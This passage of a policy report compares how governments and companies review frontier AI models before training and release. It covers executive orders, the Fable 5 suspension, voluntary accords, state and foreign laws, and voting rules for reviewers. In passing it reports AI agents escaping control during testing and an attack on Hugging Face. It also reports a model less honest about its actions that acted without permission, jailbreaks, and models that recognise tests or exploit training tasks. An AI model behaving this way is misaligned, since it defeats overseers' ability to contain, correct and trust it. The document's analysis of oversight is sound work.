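President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers hacking but not other dangers, such as biological weapons and models' hidden aims. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a particular model qualifies.

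Developers can then take part in a voluntary programme, in which they may:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order doesn't require a safety case or an outside reviewer. The classified tests measure what a model can do, which is only part of the evidence a safety case needs. A developer might argue that its model is good at hacking but that its safeguards stop customers from using this ability, and the order doesn't assign anyone to check that argument. Section 3(c) states that the order doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

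Much of the programme is secret. The government completed the detailed framework in August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers receive the results only "as appropriate", the government has no deadline for responding, and a developer has little means of challenging the decision that its model is covered.

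The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on published ones and attackers could learn from them. But it could publish the review procedure, including how long a review takes, who decides and how a developer can object, without revealing the questions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. Storing sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers, the same problem Sagan described with adding guards.

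The government was already testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate models before release. It concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, a wider range of risks than the order covers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI signed first. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Details of the May agreements later disappeared from the government's website, and officials did not immediately give Reuters an explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

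### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without using the voluntary programme. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the suspension order unprecedented.

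The government was worried about a possible jailbreak that would get past the safeguards limiting what Fable 5 will do in cybersecurity. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the government had not supported its concerns with a detailed written explanation. Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

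Earlier testing had not prevented the dispute. Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* relays Anthropic's account that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private third parties had all tried to break the model's safeguards before launch. A model can pass these tests and still have a jailbreak that someone finds a week later. There was no agreed way to decide how serious the new finding was.

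In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for approved organisations, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how Anthropic had added safeguards and promised to work on standards for assessing such problems. GovCon Wire lists access and evaluation before release among four commitments Anthropic made to the government.

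In June, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to *What Should Be Done*, an essay by Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional. Ball used to work on AI policy in the White House and now works at OpenAI, but he says the essay does not represent the company's views.

Ball argues that the June order had created a de facto licensing system. The government had stopped one model and restricted another, and nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He thought even officials didn't know, and would therefore refuse every request until they had a standard. He adds that delay hurts developers, who earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, and who need feedback from large numbers of real users to improve the safeguards.

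Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any licensing power, which counts against Ball's view. The restrictions on Fable 5 also rested on export control law, and OpenAI seems to have been responding to a request. Ball's prediction was too pessimistic, because the government let Fable 5 return by the end of the month without publishing a standard.

Ball has the better argument on the practical question, though. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restrictions, he wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". So for 18 days Anthropic had needed a licence in the ordinary sense of the word, but the government had no licensing system with an application form, published criteria and the same rules for every developer.

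A developer can't make a safety case without knowing what counts as safe enough. The jailbreak was a reason to doubt that Fable 5's safeguards worked. In an ordinary review, Anthropic would have seen the evidence, replied to it and argued that the remaining risk was acceptable. The government may have had classified reasons for acting quickly, and a wrongly approved model could do far more damage than an 18-day interruption. But blocking a model isn't the same as reviewing its safety case, and outsiders can't tell whether the rejection was justified.

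### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The National Law Review describes the four layers of checking that the companies agreed to:

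1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the danger that a model breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, the monitoring and the means of detecting problems.
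4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the Accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or whether the company has to publish the result.

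The Accord also doesn't require a check of each model before release. Its auditors examine a company's controls, and good controls can still let through a model that is unsafe for a reason nobody thought of. A company could meet all four commitments without writing an argument that a particular model is safe enough.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met by then. The first auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards for assessing the controls. The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and acknowledge that audit standards are still needed,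 according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company that breaks a public promise. This wouldn't apply to a new developer that never signed the Accord, since it hasn't promised anything. Cato likes the Accord's flexibility but worries that the government's powers are undefined. A company can't tell whether a good audit protects it from legal action, or whether the government might respond to a bad one with export controls, as it did with Fable 5.

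Congress could replace these promises with law. A pending bill would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. If all 56 senators supported an AI bill, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans, so a strong law is unlikely while Trump opposes it.

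### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes how far third parties took part. The law does not require outside review, so a developer can comply even if it reports that no third party took part.

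SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, which most of the other regimes neglect. Developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries give officials some information about models that the public can't use yet, but not necessarily the evidence behind the developer's conclusions.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be out of date, but waiting to regulate leaves the public exposed. California's law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials some power to verify their claims. The report calls the law a first step and wants California to strengthen its system for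 evaluating models. The state's ability to verify claims is still limited, because a developer's summary is hard to check without access to the model.

New York and Illinois have followed California's example. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, which go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual third-party audits.

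An annual audit is useful, but it checks the company's practices, not whether a new model is safe to release. It also comes too late for models that last only a few months. If an auditor came every January, a model released in February and replaced in June would be out of date before the auditor first looked at it. The developer would need a separate check of each model to catch flaws before the public was exposed to them.

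Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, required developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

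California's strongest action against a frontier developer so far responded to incidents that had already happened, and it relied on much older laws. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and related incidents, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

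No court has tested these allegations yet. If California wins, the case would support Cato's idea that authorities can hold companies to their public safety promises.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law that makes a developer submit a frontier model for testing. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models before release with developers' agreement. It studies whether a model can help with hacking or with chemical or biological weapons, whether it can act on its own in dangerous ways, and whether experts can break its safeguards.

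In an early example from 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and for the strength of its safeguards. In November, about a month after Anthropic released the model, they reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes could share their findings with Anthropic, but they couldn't require it to delay the release or fix anything.

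The British institute's lack of power over developers has some advantages. A company may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, if the tester can't use the results to block the product. The institute can also publish awkward findings without having to defend a decision to ban or approve the model. But the developer decides which models the institute sees and how long it has to test them, and no official has to read the developer's whole argument. Although the institute has done a lot to develop safety cases for AI, no British regulator asks developers for them.

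### China

China requires the most formal check before release. Its rules, in force since August 2023, apply to generative AI services that are open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the process, and each of its levels has its own task.

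| Stage | Who does it | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer, or an assessor it hires | Training data, safeguards and the model's answers, under a national technical standard |
| Provincial review | The regulator's local office | The developer's documents, and the model's answers to the office's own questions |
| Registration | The regulator's central office | The application as a whole, before the service goes on a public register |

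The technical standard is much more specific than anything in Europe or America. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers checked by hand, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

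This is full joint verification, because a developer and two levels of government must all finish checking the same service before it can launch. Local officials also write their own questions, so a model that has learned to pass the developer's test won't automatically pass theirs.

The process is much weaker as a check on catastrophic risk. A chatbot can meet the 90% standard with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or misleading answers, but a model that gave working instructions for a toxin one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. The developer also doesn't have to argue that the test results make harm unlikely. The rules apply only to services for the public, so a company can use a powerful model internally without registering it.

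*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment whenever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for thresholds set in advance and ways for people to take over or shut the system down.

### Can state bodies judge a safety case?

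A government body needs enough skilled staff to follow the argument, enough access to check the evidence, and enough independence to report unfavourable findings. The American centre has had trouble with all three.

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It hired a director in April, but senior officials fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since. According to Ball, staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model, and couldn't talk to other agencies.

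The centre's annual budget of $10 million would not cover much of this work. OpenAI gave the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack AI credits worth about $400,000, or 4% of that budget, and their investigation was limited in scope. If the centre had to pay for similar work on every major release from five developers, it would have little left for salaries. The NSA has far more expertise in hacking, but that doesn't help verify claims about biology or hidden aims.

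The centre's access is also limited. It depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and the June order offers access to models but doesn't mention training records or logs of internal use, which a reviewer needs to check some claims in a safety case. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand information and fine a developer that refuses. But it has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how well it can use them.

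Critics worry that industry and politics could compromise the centre's independence. In May, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the centre was too close to industry, since it worked through voluntary agreements and described itself as industry's main point of contact in government. She wanted a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own funding and computers. By November, the Associated Press had reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money, while others fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the government or the industry.

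The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The question of independence is now harder to settle, because outsiders can't compare the centre's findings with what the companies and other testers reported. They also can't tell whether the centre is doing good classified work or very little.

The weakness extends beyond the United States. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh compared 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that developers comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling risky deployments or for sharing incident reports. The comparison relies on announced arrangements, so it may miss secret work and give countries credit for bodies that do little in practice. Its contributors also include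 several large Chinese AI companies.

On this evidence, CAISI could help test particular claims, especially about weapons and hacking, but it couldn't review complete safety cases from all the leading developers. Britain's institute is better funded and has studied safety cases more closely, but it has no authority to demand or reject one. The European Commission has that authority but may receive the developer's full argument only after release. China's regulator reviews services before release but isn't set up to judge an argument about catastrophic risk.

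| Regime | Safety case or similar | Outside review | Government review | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Model Report that justifies release, for companies that follow the Code | Independent evaluators under the Code, with two exceptions | AI Office receives the report; the Commission can investigate | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
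| US: Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Classified hacking tests, if the developer agrees | No, though the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| US: White House Accord | No | Auditor chosen by the company, who checks its controls | No | No |
| California: SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Not required, but the developer must disclose any | State receives risk summaries and incident reports | No |
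| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Not required | State office receives incident reports | No |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Safety framework | Annual audit | State oversight, but no review of each release | No |
| UK | No | Voluntary | AI Security Institute tests models if the developer agrees | No |
| China | Self-assessment against a technical standard | Optional, if the developer hires an assessor | Provincial review, then central review | Yes, for public services that the rules cover |

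## Who should make the final decision, and by what rule?

Outside China, the developer usually decides whether to release a frontier model, although the US government overrode Anthropic's decision on Claude Fable 5 for 18 days. Most proposals to change who decides fit one of four designs.

| Design | Who reviews the case | Who decides | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | Company staff and outside assessors | Senior management, overseen by the board | OpenAI's current process |
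| A regulator approves | A third party, which reports to the regulator | The regulator | Proposed mandatory vetting by CAISI, the American testing centre |
| A licensed verifier certifies | A private body with a government licence | The same private body | Proposals by Hadfield and Clark, and by Fathom |
| One body tests and another decides | A state assessment body | A separate regulator | The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, though its testers are private |

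### The developer decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company the final decision. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside assessors such as Apollo can add evidence and publish criticism, but they have no vote. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. This would make it harder for OpenAI's managers to ignore bad news quietly.

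The best argument for this design is that the people who know the model best can act on a problem immediately. In September 2026, OpenAI acted on two problems without needing an order from outside the company. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

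The main objection to letting the company decide is that it loses money whenever it says no. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say nothing changed. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and recognises that its security practices need to improve faster.

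OpenAI has since given senior safety staff a veto, which defenders of the design can cite in reply, but a company can also rewrite its own rules. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not increase overall risk. A careless release by one developer could therefore lead another to lower its safety requirements.

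In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety regulation based on models' capabilities. Such regulation could still leave the release decision with the company.

### A regulator approves

Sexton (2026), of the centre-left American think tank Third Way, argues in *Check Before Launch* that vetting should be mandatory and that any frontier model that fails should stay off the market. He points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. CAISI could do the vetting, since it is a public body with a clear role and could use classified information more easily than a private company. A third-party report would save it some of the work.

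Sexton's strongest argument is about equal treatment. The government acted against Fable 5 after another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable and asks whether a phone call about a jailbreak in that model would have led the government to act the same way. With a statutory process, the government's response would depend less on a developer's relationship with the White House.

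He acknowledges two drawbacks. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide, while developers release new models every few months. A government with formal power over releases could also abuse that power for reasons unrelated to safety.

Before the Fable 5 dispute, Dean Ball opposed licensing in an April column for The Economist, *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for one licensing body to handle. He expects both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on that body, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a fundamental technology.

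The argument about variety is weaker if the regulator judges only safety cases for catastrophic harm. Ball's own list of the most serious categories is short, and includes cyber-attacks, biological weapons and systems that act on their own for long periods. His worry about political pressure is stronger, but the Fable 5 dispute showed that a standing government veto "is already the status quo", as Sexton puts it. A law could at least require published criteria, written reasons and a deadline.

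### Licensed verifiers certify

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes a design that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023. The nonprofit Fathom has a similar proposal. In both, government sets standards for the outcomes that developers must achieve, and it licenses private independent verification organisations. Developers that choose to join must get a certificate from a licensed verifier, and in return they receive partial protection from some kinds of liability. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. Verifiers could also penalise developers under Hadfield and Clark's version, but not under Fathom's.

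Supporters want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable and specialists to establish whether a model meets that standard. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, hopes this would "insulate the facts" from political choices. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests. Much of the expertise is already outside government, and Ball names METR and Apollo in his column among the groups that could inspect developers. He wants a network of such groups to check safety claims and answer officials' questions, but does not propose giving them the final decision on a release.

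Scholl thinks competition would make verifiers worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. A bank denied the top rating could go to a more compliant agency, so agencies had a reason to be generous, and any penalty was years away. AI verifiers would similarly compete to be fast and cheap while meeting the minimum standard. Scholl adds that some customers might prefer a lightly checked model, because they would not bear most of the harm if it failed. He also doubts that facts can be kept separate from politics, since vaccines are safe and still became a political issue.

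A regulator could stop developers from shopping for verifiers by assigning verifiers at random. Scholl replies that this would remove the competition meant to improve the tests. This is true if verifiers compete for developers' business, but they could compete for assignments instead. The regulator might give more work to verifiers that find more flaws planted in practice cases, provided those flaws are realistic.

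The FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act would both create such verifiers in the United States. Sexton finds another gap in these bills, since neither requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

### One body tests and another decides

A state body that only tests, like Britain's AI Security Institute, is free to report an awkward result. The regulator can then weigh that result against other considerations. If the regulator publishes the test report, everyone can see when it has ignored a warning.

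No government works quite this way for frontier AI, but a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, comes close. A licensed private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

Sexton objects that handing the decision to the Secretary delays action and exposes it to politics. Whoever decides may also fail to understand the tests or overrule the testers, as FAA managers did on the 737 MAX. The regulator could reduce this risk by giving written reasons whenever it departs from the testers' conclusions. The law could also let the testers impose a short hold while the regulator considers an urgent finding. Truly separating the testers from the regulator would require each to have an independent head. CAISI and the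 bureau that handles export controls are both in the Commerce Department, so one political appointee could put pressure on both.

For the most dangerous models, it looks best to have different bodies do the testing and make the final decision, provided the testers have enough staff and can publish their findings. Otherwise, a regulator would be signing off on tests it could not judge, and a company that stops its own releases might do better.

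### How many reviewers have to agree?

Suppose three reviewers judge each safety case independently. Each mistakenly passes 20% of unsafe systems and refuses 10% of safe ones. The rule for combining their votes makes a large difference:

| Rule | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% |
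| Any one can approve | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |

Under the last rule, a developer can try one verifier after another until one approves. With five verifiers, 67% of unsafe systems would eventually get a certificate, and with ten, 89%, even if every verifier is honest and equally strict. If competition also made verifiers more lenient, so that each passed 40% of unsafe systems, 78% would get a certificate with three verifiers. Assigning a verifier at random and allowing no second try would bring the false approval rate back to that of a single verifier.

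The choice between unanimity and a two-thirds majority depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. Compared with a two-thirds majority, unanimity stops about 10 more unsafe systems but also refuses about 219 more safe ones. Unanimity is therefore the better rule if one false approval does more than about 23 times as much harm as one false rejection. If only 10 of the 1,000 are unsafe, that threshold rises to about 250 times.

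A majority is probably enough for a chatbot that might give rude answers. But if a model might help someone start a pandemic, a false approval could easily be thousands of times worse than a few weeks' delay, which favours unanimity. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If they always made the same mistakes, every rule would have the same error rates as a single reviewer, 20% and 10%.

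*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for something like unanimity inside the company. Four groups would have to sign off on a risky deployment, and each could halt work in an emergency. The essay's example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the fatal launch but not veto it.

A veto may also lead management to appoint more lenient reviewers. If the company replaced its three strict reviewers with lenient ones who each passed half of all unsafe systems, a unanimity rule would let through 12.5% of unsafe systems. That is more than the strict reviewers would let through by majority vote. Someone other than the managers whose projects are under review should therefore choose who holds a veto.

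Requiring government approval also adds a veto, because a developer can always decide not to release a model. If the developer and regulator each had the error rates above, both would approve 4% of unsafe systems, and at least one would reject 19% of safe ones.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply unanimity to training runs, because each senior reviewer has a veto. They also contain the most detailed published procedure for handling disagreement inside an AI company. They cover reinforcement learning, and ask the training team for evidence in three areas:

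- **Alignment:** Staff and AI agents look for faulty training tasks that a model could exploit to score well by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, and set a level at which this would block the run. As The Indian Express explains, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its thoughts.
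- **Containment:** The team isolates the model from outside systems and repeatedly attacks its own barriers to find weaknesses. It stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** Automated monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and that accountability reportedly counts in performance reviews. After a serious incident, researchers investigate what in the training caused it, and OpenAI publishes the conclusions. Employees can ask to see the original records.

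The training team's duty to answer the dissenting report improves on what happened to the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives, because managers can't leave the report unanswered without breaking the company's own procedure. But the guidelines assign the dissent to a particular person, whereas those two employees raised their concerns without being asked. The team should also have to answer any employee's written warning about the run.

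The training team also needs to settle each objection, rather than just reply that it has considered the concern. It could fix the problem, give evidence that the objection is wrong, or accept the remaining risk and name the person who accepted it.

The three vetoes, held by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, are less independent than they look. aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, reports that a 2026 reorganisation put OpenAI's safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. A head of safety who vetoes a run may therefore be blocking a superior's project. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management makes the decision alone.

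Mowshowitz also worries that relying on a list of known risks may miss the one that matters. He thinks a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He is right, because the attempt is still evidence about the model's aims. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice but not a true safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### Appeals, conditions and liability

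If a developer appeals a refusal, a fresh hearing before a second reviewer would have the same weakness as shopping for a reviewer. With the error rates above, false approvals would rise from 20% to 36%, while false rejections would fall from 10% to 1%. An appeal panel should instead check whether the reviewer misread the evidence or broke the rules. New evidence should go back to the original reviewer. Reviewers who voted against an approval should be able to appeal too, and the model should stay in its current setting until the panel decides.

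Approval can also come with conditions. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For releases, Sexton suggests letting trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first, and making decisions temporary and reversible where possible. This gives reviewers evidence from real use before millions of people have access. However, a small run or a group of trusted users may not bring out the behaviour that matters. OpenAI acknowledges in its guidelines that each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

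Conditions have to be specific enough for someone to check, and "improve monitoring" is too vague. OpenAI's August rules aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. A reviewer could check both time limits in the logs, but an agent could still keep running for about an hour. OpenAI's newer emergency control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家, so most of the delay would come from people deciding whether to give the order.

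When an approved system causes harm, the law must decide who pays. The Hadfield–Clark and Fathom designs partly protect certified developers from liability, which gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme but also leaves them with less to lose if a verifier misses a flaw. Scholl notes that when auditors fail, lenders and shareholders bear much of the loss, and that the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000.

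The developer should remain liable for most harm because it knows the most about the model and can do the most to prevent an accident. Any protection from liability could cover only risks that the developer disclosed and the verifier explicitly accepted, so a developer that hid a bad test result would get no benefit from the certificate. The verifier should be liable for its own negligence, such as signing a report it has not read.

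### Before training, internal use or release?

Sam Altman said in September that AI companies wrote their older safety policies mainly for the release of a finished model. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*, he said OpenAI now also makes an explicit safety assessment before any training run it expects to increase capabilities significantly. The break-ins of 2026 support this change because they happened during testing.

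A dangerous model needs approval at each of three points, but the question is different each time.

| Decision | Main question | Evidence available | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a large training run | Can the developer contain and monitor whatever the run produces? | Attacks on the containment; smaller runs; earlier versions | Company reviewers with vetoes, with outside access to the case |
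| Allow internal use | Can staff safely give the model access to code, tools and the internet? | Tests of the trained model; monitoring during training | The same reviewers and an outside assessor |
| Release to the public | Do the safeguards work against people who try to misuse the model? | Tests of the complete product; records of internal use | A regulator, for models above a danger threshold |

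The last column is a compromise. A regulator that had to approve every training run would need to understand work that changes from week to week, and could hold up harmless experiments. But if the company makes the first two decisions, an outside body sees the case only if the company grants access or the law requires it. If the developer expects a run to produce a model able to escape its controls, it would be a mistake to wait until release to involve the regulator.

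OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction by capability level. A model rated "High" must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Capability thresholds matter because a model just below one needs fewer safeguards. In a proposal reported on 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, the developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor the model.

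A developer can track perplexity during training, before the model can do much harm. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Perplexity could still be useful as an early signal, as long as a high score on a direct test of dangerous abilities also triggers a review.

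### When should an approval lapse?

An approval should have an expiry date, and certain changes should reopen the case before then. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, to comply with EU rules, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

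Six months is a long time in this industry. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a successor could be ready long before the first reassessment. The changes that reopen a case therefore matter more than the date. For the toxin case, they might include:

- any further training that raises the model's score on the toxicologists' questions above an agreed level
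- a new tool, such as access to a laboratory's ordering system
- a jailbreak that works on the public product
- evidence that the model recognised the original questions as a test

The first two are changes the developer makes, so it can hold them back until a reviewer has looked at the revised case. It may learn of the others only after release, so it needs a plan for what to switch off during the review.

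Withdrawing approval may not undo the harm. The August 2026 paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raises three timing problems in its example of a robotics company that uses a frontier model to write code. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it, the model's capabilities may grow while the safety case is in force, and some of the code it wrote may already be in robots that customers have bought. Switching off the model would not remove that code, so the safety case needs to include a way to find and replace it.

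### Can review keep up with releases?

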